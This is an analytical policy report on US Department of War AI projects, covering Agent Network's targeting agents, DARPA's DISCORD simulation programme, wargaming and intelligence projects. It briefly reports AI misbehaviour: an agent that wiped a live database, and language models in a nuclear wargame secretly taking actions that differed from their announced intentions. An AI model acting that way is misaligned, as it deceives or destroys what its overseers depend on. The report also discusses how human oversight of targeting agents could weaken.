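### How far down the kill chain?

In the memo, Hegseth set Agent Network's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Executing a kill chain normally includes the strike, but the department now says the agents will not carry out strikes on their own.

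The two statements can be reconciled. Once a commander has approved a strike on the launcher, agents could send the order to a drone unit, warn friendly aircraft to stay clear and later compare images from before and after. They would take part in the execution without choosing the target or firing. The release may also describe only a first version, with the memo's wider scope still to come. Neither document would prevent that, since Hegseth did not mention human approval in the memo and a press release is not an order. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select and engage targets, so software that only recommends targets probably does not need the directive's special review.

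Technology would not be much of an obstacle to moving from recommending strikes to ordering them. Maven already carries a target digitally from the sensor to the shooter. If the agents' options enter the same workflow, only a software permission would separate a recommended strike from an ordered one, and an administrator could change it in minutes. Congress might usefully ask who controls that permission and whether a commander can approve a whole class of targets in advance.

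Campaign planning, at the other end of the range, has attracted less notice. The release covers battle management, decision support and targeting but not campaign planning, although Perez lists operational planning among the uses. Speed matters less in campaign planning, because a staff that spends months on a plan gains little from receiving options in seconds. It gains more from options that account for the fuel supply.

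### What a commander can check

"Within seconds" describes how fast the options appear. The release sets no time limit for the commander's choice, but the project aims to cut the time between noticing something and acting on it, and the launcher in the example might be under a bridge in ten minutes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, notes that time pressure may make human oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful."

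In a few seconds, a commander can read the options and see whether the target's position makes sense on the map. In a few minutes, the commander or an analyst can open the satellite image, check when it was taken and read the intercepted message. Finding out whether the vehicle on the road is the launcher may require a second sensor, which would take much longer. Nebula's links to the original data should help most with the checks that take minutes. The links cannot reveal a report that the agents never opened, or show that the enemy sent a radio message as a trick.

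#### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine "automation bias". It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. The opposite fault, "algorithm aversion", is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

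Their own experiment is the most recent direct test with future officers. In May 2025 they surveyed cadets taking a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. Each cadet tried to identify a target in a hypothetical military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier study.

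The cadets' trust was better calibrated than the civilians', and they were less prone to distorted judgement about the algorithm's advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The two groups also differed in nationality and motivation.

This is moderately good news for Agent Network, because it suggests that training helps, and a combatant commander has had far more of it than a cadet. But outperforming civilians doesn't show that the cadets did well. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on it. The cadets also had to identify a target themselves before they saw any advice, so they had their own judgement to compare it with. A commander who first learns of the launcher from an agent has no such judgement. Agent Network could copy this feature of the experiment by sometimes showing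 an analyst the evidence before the agents' conclusion, though this would be somewhat slower.

Older research suggests something similar. In a review of studies of people working with AI advice, nine found automation bias and four did not (*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025)). Several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their work, and where experts did show bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. Military staff are experts with a great deal at stake, so they should do better than the average participant. The findings are less reassuring for predictive targeting, because most of the studies that found bias asked people to judge predictions, which are harder to assess than facts.

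Accuracy can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports the same worry about ordinary chatbots, whose remaining mistakes are plausible and well written. If the agents' first 99 recommendations are right, a commander has good reason to accept the next one and little practice at rejecting them.

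Human control can also fail earlier, when someone sets how confident the software must be. Israel used a system called Lavender to search for suspected combatants in Gaza, and early reports said operators approved its suggestions in seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and that the results reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. An equivalent setting in Agent Network would determine which possible launchers appear on the screen. The department has not disclosed whether there is one or who would set it.

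### Sikka's argument from computation

Defense One's report on the launch raised a separate doubt about whether language models can do such work at all. It cited a July 2025 paper by Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the technology company Infosys, and Varin Sikka of Stanford University. *Hallucination Stations* argues that a language model cannot reliably carry out a task that needs more computation than the model performs.

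A language model reads text as "tokens", which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time by comparing all the tokens with one another. If the input has N tokens and the model represents each as a list of d numbers, the work grows roughly in proportion to N² × d. The work depends on the length of the text, not on the difficulty of the question. The Sikkas found that a small model from Meta's Llama family ran 109,243,372,873 operations on any input of 17 tokens, whether the user wanted an explanation of renewable energy or the answer to an algebra puzzle.

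They combine this with the time-hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. Under this theorem, some problems can be solved in a given amount of computing time but not in substantially less. The Sikkas conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of size n that takes on the order of n³ steps or more. They also count a correct answer reached by luck as a hallucination.

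Checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. The Sikkas' example is a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities. Confirming by brute force that a proposed route is the shortest requires comparing it with every other possible route, of which there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A second agent told to check the first would face the same limit. This part of the argument bears most on Agent Network, since having agents check one another is an obvious safeguard.

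It is true that no machine can finish a calculation in fewer steps than the calculation needs, but the theorem covers much less than the paper implies. The task is part of the prompt, so n is smaller than N, and n³ can exceed N² × d only if the prompt has more than d tokens. In many models, d is several thousand. A cubic task in a 17-token prompt takes at most a few thousand steps, for which 109 billion operations is plenty. One of the examples is also wrong. The Sikkas claim that a model cannot say how many strings of length k one can make from n tokens, because listing them all takes nᵏ steps. But anyone can calculate the number without listing the strings. It is nᵏ, so ten tokens make 1,000 strings of length three.

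#### The reply from tools and many steps

A model can also do more work by writing a longer answer, because it performs a new round of computation for every token. "Reasoning" models use this by writing out intermediate steps. The Sikkas doubted that it would help much, partly because the number of extra tokens is far too small for many tasks. They pointed to experiments by Apple researchers with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 discs take 1,048,575. A model that tries to write out every move will probably run out of space or make a mistake.

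An agent that can run programs does not need to write out the million moves itself. It can write a dozen lines of code, and an ordinary computer will list the moves without error. The calculation happens outside the language model, so the limit on the model's own computation no longer determines the result. The Sikkas largely accept this. They write that several models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and they mention systems that combine models with more rigorous methods. Agent Network, with several models connected to Maven's data, looks much more like such a system than like the single model in their theorem.

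*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) offers a more general answer to impossibility proofs. A proof that a model must fail on some inputs does not show that it will often fail on the inputs people give it.

The use of agents has also advanced since July 2025. In late 2026 they routinely write programs, run them and correct their own work from the results. Illia Pashkov of SINT Labs told Defense One in June that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. The armed forces are planning on that basis. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that by October a task force at Army Cyber Command had "mapped out" an entire team of agents, including network analysts, to protect networks. That effort is separate from Agent Network, and the team is planned rather than working, but few commanders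 seem to think agents are incapable of complex work.

The part of Sikka's argument that holds up is useful engineering advice. Suppose an officer wants to assign 20 aircraft to 20 targets so that the aircraft fly the shortest total distance. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair them, and a language model that guesses will probably miss the best one. Standard software finds it in a fraction of a second. The agent should call that software, and its log should record the call.

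An agent's ability to tell a missile launcher from a milk tanker, however, depends on the image, the intercepted message and whether the enemy is trying to deceive. If the evidence is poor, the agent can follow every step correctly and still be wrong, no matter how much computing power it has.

### Confidence without oversight

Pashkov's warning about confident agents that operate without limits, activity logs or anyone responsible for them applies to that kind of error. He mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live database. Defense One paraphrased him as saying that agents cannot detect when they are going wrong unless someone implements them carefully.

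Lumbra's software addresses two of his three conditions, at least in design, with Astrolabe as the leash and Nebula as the logbook. The department has said the agents scan and present information, which would not require permission to change anything. If they can only read data, they cannot wipe a database of friendly positions. They would need wider permissions to send orders or update records, as "kill chain execution" might require.

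The commander is responsible for the decision to strike, but responsibility for the agents' errors is less clear. If agents in European Command's system mistake a milk tanker for a launcher, the fault could lie with the AI model's developer, Lumbra's coordination, the data in Maven or an officer who set the certainty level too low. The CDAO leads the project with three commands and two main contractors, and the department has not explained who would investigate such an error or who could switch the agents off.

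### What the announcement establishes

The press release is good evidence of who is in charge of the project, which companies the department chose and what its officials want the public to believe about the system. Its statement that commanders remain in charge is also useful, because reporters and members of Congress can cite it if practice changes. The release provides almost no evidence of how well the system performs, since it gives no accuracy figure and names no unit that has used the agents. Stanley calls the project "warfighting AI at operational scale", but the same text promises testing "throughout development and fielding", so at least some of the development was evidently still to come.

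The department has cut back the staff who do the "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" it promised, which makes the promise less reassuring. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians.

A useful test would measure errors as well as speed. Evaluators could run the agents on recorded data from a past exercise, where they know what happened, and count the real developments the agents missed and the false ones they reported. They could then show the agents' options to working staffs and record how often people rejected a bad one. The department could publish these rates without revealing any targets.

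It does not appear to have done so. As of early December 2026, there are no public test results for Agent Network or public reports of its use in an operation. No member of Congress seems to have questioned the department about it publicly. Secrecy may explain much of this, since the agents work mainly with classified data. But officials have talked publicly about Maven, which is just as sensitive. When Stanley and Mazol praised AI's part in the war in September, all the successes in Harper's account were Maven's.

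The latest public mention of Agent Network seems to be in Wheatley's business article of 10 November. Lumbra had raised $25 million from investors, and its role in the project was one of its credentials as it looked for customers in healthcare, finance and law.

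## Ender's Foundry: a research solicitation for AI-driven simulation

Agent Network is meant to give commanders options, and Ender's Foundry would help test such options in simulated battles. In the memo that the Department of War released, Hegseth gave the project one sentence, saying it should speed up AI-enabled simulation, including "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops", to keep the US ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries".

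Breaking Defense pointed out that the name refers to Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*. In the book, a boy wins what he thinks are training simulations, then learns that he was commanding real fleets. The name is a slightly unsettling choice for a project that connects simulations to real operations.

### The two loops

Hegseth did not define either loop. "Sim-dev" most naturally means that simulation results guide development. Suppose engineers are writing software that steers a drone without GPS. They fly the drone 10,000 times overnight in simulation, find that it gets lost over water, correct the code and run the simulation again. Real test flights then show that the simulated wind was too gentle, so the engineers correct the simulator too.

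In "sim-ops", units use simulation to inform operations. For example, a battalion might have to get 30 supply trucks across a river before dawn. Its staff enter the current positions of the trucks and of known enemy drones into a simulation, run the crossing a few hundred times for each bridge, and find that traffic usually backs up on the eastern bridge while the trucks are within the enemy's range. After the real crossing, they compare what happened with what the simulation predicted and adjust the simulation.

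The battalion's loop is harder than the engineers' because the battalion has a few hours rather than weeks, and a mistake may kill people rather than lose a drone. The public evidence for Ender's Foundry is mainly about the battalion's loop.

### DARPA's DISCORD programme

DARPA, the research agency behind the earlier swarm experiments, published the solicitation on 15 May 2026. The agency writes on its programme page, *DISCORD*, that the effort "implements Ender's Foundry". The agency wants a "tactics engine" that combines live sensor data with detailed simulation and quickly produces new tactics as a battle changes. The commander would receive "a portfolio of diverse strategies" rather than one recommended plan.

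The programme will last 24 months, in two phases of 12 months each, according to the notice reproduced by FedOps, a listing site for government contracts. DARPA expects to pay several "performers", its word for the companies and universities that do the research. It also lists methods they might use:

- Reduced-order modelling simplifies the physics so that a simulation can run quickly, perhaps on a small computer near the front.
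- Model-predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, measures the result and plans again.
- Recurrence quantification analysis looks for moments when a changing system returns to an earlier state. It might reveal, for example, that an air-defence battery keeps repeating the same pattern of moves.

Much of the rest is restricted because the solicitation is controlled unclassified information, and companies had to request the addendum containing the evaluation criteria by 26 May. Sweetspot's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* (2026), a procurement listing, has machine-written summaries of the solicitation and of DARPA's 7 May briefing for companies. They describe three areas of work: an "Asymmetric Advantage Engine" that generates strategies, better cooperation between people and AI, and experiments that test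 the results. DARPA would drop weaker teams along the way and finish with an exercise against enemy tactics new to the system, combining real troops using real equipment, people in simulators and computer-controlled forces.

Eric Davis of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office manages the programme, and staff from IDA and MITRE, two non-profit research organisations, are to help evaluate it, according to Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for AI-Driven Tactical Decision Support (DISCORD Program)* (2026). This arrangement is healthier than the memo's, in which the CDAO defines the measures for its own projects.

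An earlier DARPA programme, SCEPTER, pursued the same basic idea. Under it, BAE Systems won $8.3 million to work on machine-generated strategies, which were to go through trusted simulations and "thorough human review" (Intelligence Community News' *BAE Systems wins DARPA SCEPTER contract*). DISCORD's main addition seems to be the live data, which should let the software revise its tactics during a fight.

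DARPA does not appear to have announced any DISCORD awards as of early December 2026, five months after the proposal deadline. A wait of that length is not unusual, and the restrictions may limit what the winners can publish.

### Why one best plan is not enough

An opponent who can work out the best plan can prepare for it. Suppose a commander can attack along a northern or a southern road, and the enemy has one reserve force, which can guard only one of them. The attacker's chances of success are as follows:

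| | Enemy guards north | Enemy guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 20% | 90% |
| Attack south | 60% | 30% |

If the enemy tosses a coin to decide which road to guard, attacking north succeeds 55% of the time and attacking south 45%, so software that looks for a single optimum will recommend north every time. But an enemy with similar software, or one that has watched the last few attacks, will guard north, and the chance of success drops to 20%. Always attacking south is only a little better, because the enemy will move its reserve there and the chance of success will be 30%.

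The attacker does better by choosing at random, going north three times in ten and south seven times in ten:

- If the enemy guards north, the chance is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%.
- If the enemy guards south, it is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%.

These proportions guarantee the attacker more than any others would, and the enemy gains nothing from learning them as long as it cannot tell which road the attacker will take next. Game theorists call choosing at random in fixed proportions a mixed strategy.

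More options improve the attacker's odds further. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on an open road and 20% on a guarded one, and the enemy can still guard only one road. An attacker who chooses at random succeeds 55% of the time with two roads, 67% with three and 72.5% with four. But a track beside the northern road adds nothing if the same reserve can cover both, which is presumably why DARPA asks for strategies that are "genuinely diverse".

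Against an enemy who really does toss a coin, the mixed strategy still succeeds only 48% of the time, seven points less than always going north. The benefit of being unpredictable disappears if the software ranks its options and busy commanders always take the top one. DARPA counts on commanders to exercise their own judgement in ways that adversaries "cannot poison, stymie, or accurately predict". That claim is too strong, because an enemy can study commanders' habits too.

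### When the simulation is wrong

The percentages in such a table would come from a simulator, and searching through many plans can turn a small error in the simulator into a large one. Suppose the software tries 1,000 plans whose real chances of success all lie between 40% and 60%. The simulator treats a marsh as firm ground, so it scores the ten plans that send vehicles across the marsh 30 points too high, at 70% or more. It scores the other 990 plans correctly, at no more than 60%, so the ten overrated plans rank highest.

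The software will also learn the wrong lessons if the simulation misrepresents the enemy. If the simulated enemy chases every decoy, for example, the software will learn to rely on decoys. These errors are harder to find than errors about terrain, because engineers can survey the ground but can't directly observe an opponent's intentions.

Looking for unusual strategies could make the problem worse, since engineers have had the least reason to check how the simulator handles unusual situations. The ten marsh plans might look very different on a map, but a portfolio offers no protection if all its plans depend on the same mistake.

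DARPA's first safeguard is live data. If a drone photographs standing water, or the leading vehicle gets stuck, the software can correct its picture of the ground and rank the marsh plans lower. This works well for things that sensors can measure, but an enemy can also feed the sensors false information. In Vincent's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026), Andy Markoff, who runs the start-up, expects adversaries to "flood the battlespace with spoofed and poisoned data", and says his company therefore validates new data before any model learns from it. The article is about a planning tool for Special Operations Command that has no public link to Ender's Foundry. DARPA wants its engine to adapt continuously, but validation takes time, and the engine will be easier to fool the faster it learns from the battlefield.

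The other safeguard is human validation. DARPA wants "explainable outcomes" that operators and commanders can check. An officer who has driven across the marsh would reject those plans at once, provided the explanation includes the route. But a brilliant plan and a plan built on a simulator's error can both look strange to an experienced officer. Telling the officer which assumption the plan depends on most, such as firm ground, would be more useful than listing reasons in its favour.

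The final exercise should be a stricter test than either safeguard, because the designers will not have prepared themselves or the software for the enemy's tactics. But a single exercise produces only a few results, and repeating it hundreds of times with live troops would be too expensive.

### Language models as simulated decision-makers

DARPA's notice does not mention language models, but simulation designers may well want to use them as opponents because they cost less than human players and can play without rest. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the models would need careful checking first.

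*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models from US and Chinese developers answer nuclear policy questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, for example by describing a threat to the country's survival, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

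In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of responses that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its responses, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%). Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the country they were advising was North Korea.

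The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. In a simulation, a plan that works against a model's first answer may therefore fail against its second. This variation is also no substitute for a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses how often to make each move to suit the situation.

These numbers do not show which model has the best judgement, because the scenarios have no correct answers. Jensen and colleagues also cannot tell whether a model was wrong to treat North Korea differently, since countries may have good reasons to act differently. Some of the inconsistency may come from the changing order of the options, which can influence a model's choice. The multiple-choice format left out answers the models might otherwise have given, and each question stood alone, so no opponent responded to the model's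 choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) did include an opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

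Deadlines reversed some of the results. Claude won all of its games against the other models when there was no explicit deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75% when there was a deadline. The percentages are rough because there were so few games, but they suggest a designer could change an opponent's apparent strength by adding one line to the scenario.

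No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly. At most, it reduced the level of violence. That would be a serious flaw in a simulated enemy, because real leaders sometimes back down, as Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. A planner who tested a blockade against these models might wrongly conclude that blockades never work.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's call for wargaming systems

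DIU asked companies for simulation technology at about the same time as DARPA. In its solicitation, *All Players*, which has a deadline of 8 June 2026, the unit says the department cannot rehearse and revise its war plans at the scale and speed it needs. DIU wants at least 100 people to be able to train together in one simulated battle.

Most of the technical requirements concern aircraft. Existing simulators usually reproduce one type of plane, and their cockpits, software and screens are tightly integrated. The DIU wants cockpits that can represent several types of fighter, better headsets in place of large screens, and software that controls which players may see which classified data. It wants significant progress within one or two years, and the Air Force might install successful prototypes at a training centre in Elmendorf, Alaska.

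The DIU does not mention Ender's Foundry in its call, and no public document seems to make the DIU's effort part of that project. The effort may be one of the "fast-follow" projects that Hegseth ordered from the rest of the department, but that is a guess. The two would complement each other, because a hundred pilots in a shared simulation could try out DISCORD's tactics and would probably find faults that a computer-controlled enemy would miss.

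### Twenty-four months against six

DARPA's solicitation shows that the department has turned Hegseth's sentence into a research programme with a manager, a timetable and a planned final test. It is not evidence that the tactics engine is possible, because DARPA funds research partly to find out whether such things can work.

The timetable does not fit the memo's six-month rule. The first demonstration by transition-partner users was due by 9 July 2026, the same day DARPA's page gives as the deadline for proposals to do the work. According to a G2Xchange listing with the same title as Sweetspot's, an amendment "significantly revised" the submission dates at some point, but a change of a few weeks would not make the timetable fit. If the research begins in January 2027, it will end in December 2028, almost three years after Hegseth signed the memo.

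There is little sign of any other part of Ender's Foundry, such as an improved version of an existing simulator, that the CDAO could have used to meet the deadline. Sweetspot's summary of the May briefing treats DISCORD and Ender's Foundry as two names for the same programme, which suggests that the research is most or all of the project. The department has also not named a transition partner for the project, so it is unclear whose troops would have held the demonstration. When Stanley told Congress in May that all seven projects had been launched, he may have meant little more for Ender's Foundry than that DARPA was asking for proposals.

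DARPA's schedule is probably more sensible. Six months can be enough to connect existing products, as the CDAO is doing with Maven and Lumbra's software in Agent Network, but it is not enough to build a new simulator and find the problems in it. The first real evidence of progress could come at the end of the first phase, around the end of 2027 on the same assumption, if DARPA reports how many teams it has kept and what their software has beaten.

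## Open Arsenal and Project Grant: two intelligence projects with little public record

Little is public about Open Arsenal and Project Grant, the two projects that Hegseth listed under intelligence, beyond the one sentence the memo gives each. Unlike Ender's Foundry, neither appears to have a public solicitation, and neither appears to have a contract or a named leader. No budget line under either name appears to be public, although the money could be listed under another heading.

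Open Arsenal is also easy to confuse with the "AI Arsenal", a plan for data centres, but the two have no known connection beyond their similar names. Michael told a House subcommittee in May that the AI Arsenal was among the big new items in the next budget, according to Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, a transcript of the session.

Officials added a few details in the spring of 2026. In an interview for Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Mapes described Open Arsenal as a way to turn intelligence into operational capabilities faster. "Capabilities" is broader than the memo's "weapons". Stanley wrote in his testimony that both projects work by "breaking down barriers between Title 10 and Title 50 data", roughly the data of the armed forces and that of the intelligence agencies. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), Michael summed up the strategy's intelligence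 strand as "intelligence synthesis", or making sense of overwhelming amounts of data.

The official closest to both projects was Rob Malpass, the CDAO's deputy for intelligence. Malpass said at an April symposium, covered in AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security*, that Hegseth's strategy created his post. His official biography, CDAO's *Robert Malpass*, describes the job as applying intelligence data to "critical warfighting problems". Neither page mentions Open Arsenal or Project Grant, but that description fits Stanley's account. Both projects probably involve getting intelligence to people who can act on it.

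### From an enemy weapon to a countermeasure

Technical intelligence, or TechINT, is knowledge gained by examining an adversary's weapons and equipment. Analysts may have a wreck to take apart, or only photographs and recordings of radio signals. Turning what they learn into a countermeasure normally takes six steps: collection, analysis, design, testing, production and fielding.

The slowest step is sometimes a decision rather than technical work. In February 1942 British paratroopers raided a German radar station at Bruneval in northern France and carried off parts of its Würzburg radar. The British already knew of an easily made countermeasure, strips of metal foil that filled a radar screen with false echoes. They waited until July 1943 to use it, largely because they feared that the Germans would copy it.

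Suppose an enemy introduces two new attack drones today. The first receives its orders by radio, on frequencies that American jammers are not set to block. The second trails a fibre-optic cable, so it has no radio link to jam. Such drones are already common enough that one won the first Drone Dominance Gauntlet, as Owen West told the subcommittee. The times below are rough guesses to show the difference in scale.

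| Step | Against the new radio link | Against the fibre-optic drone |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors record the signal: minutes | Troops recover a wreck: hours to days |
| Analysis | Software identifies the frequencies and the pattern: minutes to hours | An engineer sees the cable at once |
| Design | Engineers write new settings for existing jammers: hours | Engineers develop another defence, such as an interceptor drone: weeks or more |
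| Testing | They jam a copy of the radio and check that friendly radios still work: hours | Crews try to stop moving drones on a range: weeks |
| Production | Someone copies a file: seconds | Factories build thousands of interceptors: months |
| Fielding | Jammers receive the file over a network: hours | Units receive the equipment and train with it: weeks to months |

The jammer update could be finished within a day. AI would help most with analysis and design, where it can compare a new signal with thousands of old ones and propose settings. But the example applies only if the jammer's antenna and amplifier can already reach the new frequencies. Otherwise, the job belongs in the right-hand column.

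It also assumes that nobody needs a new contract. Stanley wrote that his office had cut the time for awarding some contracts to as little as 45 days, and in his spoken statement he said six days. Even six days would be far too long, so the department has to secure the right to change a jammer's software when it buys the jammer. The memo should help, because in it Hegseth told managers who buy AI systems to insist on documented, modular interfaces, so that another company can connect its product "without prime contractor support".

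#### How much speed is worth

West told the subcommittee that in Ukraine, successive changes in drones and jamming decide who is ahead "month to month and sometimes week to week". If the enemy changes its radio signal every 14 days, a fix that takes ten days works for the remaining four, or 29% of the time. A fix that takes one day works 93% of the time, and one that takes an hour works more than 99% of the time. Nearly all the benefit comes from cutting the time to about a day, so a unit would lose little by spending a few more hours on tests, which might prevent an update that jams its own radios.

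#### A recognition model

Recognition models, which label objects in images, also look easy to update. Stanley wants regional computing centres that could adapt AI models to local data, for example to recognise equipment used in the Indo-Pacific. With enough computing power, retraining a model to spot a new missile launcher might take an afternoon.

The harder part is finding enough pictures of the launcher. If engineers hold back 20 photographs for a test and the model recognises the launcher in all of them, they can be 95% confident only that it would succeed at least 86% of the time on similar photographs. This is because a model with an 86% success rate would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty. If the photographs come from a military parade, they show almost nothing about how a launcher looks under camouflage netting. More computing power cannot make up for missing photographs,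 although artificial images may help with training.

Stanley said in March that he usually fields software that is about 80% right and improves it using its users' complaints, according to GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026). That is reasonable for a model whose suggestions an analyst checks, but much riskier for a jammer, because a crew that trusts it may drive into an attack it fails to stop. He also set a target of delivering new AI capabilities in a few months, down from two or three years, which is ambitious for the Pentagon but still far longer than "hours".

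#### Which reading works

New hardware takes longer still, so Open Arsenal can't be expected to design and build a missile within a day. When asked in May what he was proudest of, Michael named a faster route for new companies to supply munitions, which he said would deliver combat power "in one year, not five years". The department had just signed five contracts for low-cost munitions, with deliveries from 2027.

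That leaves new software for equipment that troops already have. Even then, "hours not years" is achievable only if the time is counted from when engineers receive a usable recording or set of images. Counting from the first sighting would include the time needed to collect that material, which depends partly on how well the enemy hides.

On this reading, Open Arsenal could save the most time just before the engineers start work. An intelligence agency may hold the recording on a Top Secret network, while the people who program the jammer work on a Secret one. Before the recording can move, someone has to remove anything that would reveal how the agency obtained it. Stanley seems to have had this kind of barrier in mind. Malpass said at the symposium that if the intelligence agencies automate processing and distribution, the forces that receive their information would need to make matching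 investments. Faster delivery would not help a jammer team that lacked the software or staff to use the information.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* warns that forced data sharing also gives attackers more ways in and increases the danger from foreign spies. Using the intelligence can reveal its source too. An enemy whose new signal stops working within hours will wonder how the Americans learned of it, and may find the sensor or the informant. A commander may sometimes do better to save a finished update for a major battle, as the British did with their foil.

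### What "dynamic pressure" could mean

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from attacking by convincing it that an attack would leave it worse off. A defender can make the attack likely to fail, or threaten to punish the attacker afterwards. Suppose a government values a successful invasion at +10, a failed one at −20 and leaving things as they are at 0. It expects to gain from invading only if it puts its chance of success above two in three. Missiles on nearby islands would deter it if they lowered its estimate from 80% to 60%.

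Such missiles are presumably what Hegseth means by a "static posture". They stay in place for years, and officials can only guess whether they affect the opponent's plans. Project Grant is supposed to replace this posture with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The most likely target is China, since Indo-Pacific Command co-leads the project and Stanley lists deterring China in that region among the aims the AI strategy supports.

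Anything more specific is interpretation, and published analysis adds little. The Foreign Policy Research Institute discusses the strategy at length but only repeats the memo's phrase for this project.

The most natural interpretation is a cycle in which the military acts, observes the response and adjusts. For example, the Navy might send a destroyer through a strait. Over the next few days, analysts would compare the opponent's flights, radar use, radio traffic and public statements with those of an ordinary week. The staff would then decide whether to repeat the passage, add aircraft or stop. Commanders already do this informally. AI could search far more data for small changes and record which actions tend to produce which responses.

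This interpretation would explain why Stanley connects Project Grant with the barrier between Title 10 and Title 50 data. To judge whether the destroyer caused a change, analysts need both an exact record of what American forces were doing and intelligence on what the opponent did. If the two records are on separate systems, an analyst might think the destroyer caused a reaction that was actually to a bomber flight the same morning.

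"Interpretable" may also have its technical meaning in AI research, which is that a person can follow a model's workings or conclusions. Project Grant might then be software that predicts how an adversary will react and shows how it reached each prediction. The two interpretations are compatible, since records from the cycle could train the software.

Both go somewhat beyond deterrence. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling used "deterrence" for trying to stop an opponent from starting something and "compellence" for trying to make it do something. Compellence is usually harder because the opponent has to give way in public. Pressure meant to make China withdraw ships, for instance, would be compellence even if the memo called it something else.

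### Measuring an attack that does not happen

When an opponent does not attack, outside observers cannot tell whether the pressure worked. The opponent may never have intended to attack, or it may have been short of money, busy with a domestic crisis or waiting for better weapons.

Years of peace therefore provide little evidence of whether the pressure works. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 4% a year without pressure and would be 2% if the pressure worked. An official who starts out 50% confident that it works should be 50.5% confident after one year without an attack, because a quiet year was 98% likely if the pressure worked and 96% likely if it didn't. After ten quiet years, the official should still be only 55% confident. AI can't improve on this by analysing the same ten years more cleverly.

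The best reply is to measure something that happens more often than war, such as flights near a neighbour's airspace, which an air force might make several times a week. The US military could choose at random which 20 of the next 40 weeks include a naval patrol, then compare the number of flights in weeks with and without one. If the average were 15 flights in weeks without a patrol and 10 in weeks with one, and the numbers did not vary much otherwise, the patrols would probably be the reason. Random timing matters because commanders normally send patrols when they are already worried, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the patrol from whatever caused the worry.

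This would be better than speculation, but fewer flights this week would not necessarily mean that an invasion is less likely next year. The opponent may be saving fuel and spare parts for one. It could also stage its reactions once it realises that someone is measuring them, for example by cutting its flights after every patrol to encourage the Americans to keep relying on patrols.

The memo's monthly demonstrations could make matters worse, because when deterrence succeeds, usually nothing happens. A leader who needs something to show Feinberg and Michael has a reason to prefer actions that provoke a visible response, even if quieter actions would deter better.

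### When pressure looks like preparation for an attack

Militaries prepare for war by moving ships, flying close to borders and testing the other side's radar. They do many of the same things to apply pressure, so an opponent has to guess their intent. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some of their forces on alert, and historians still argue about how seriously Moscow feared a real attack.

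Pressure can also make peace less attractive. In the earlier example, the government puts its chance of success at 60%, so invading is worth −2 on average and it doesn't invade. Now suppose constant pressure convinces it that its position will deteriorate, so that waiting is worth −5 instead of 0. Invading is now the better choice, although its chance of success is the same, so the pressure has caused the attack it was supposed to prevent.

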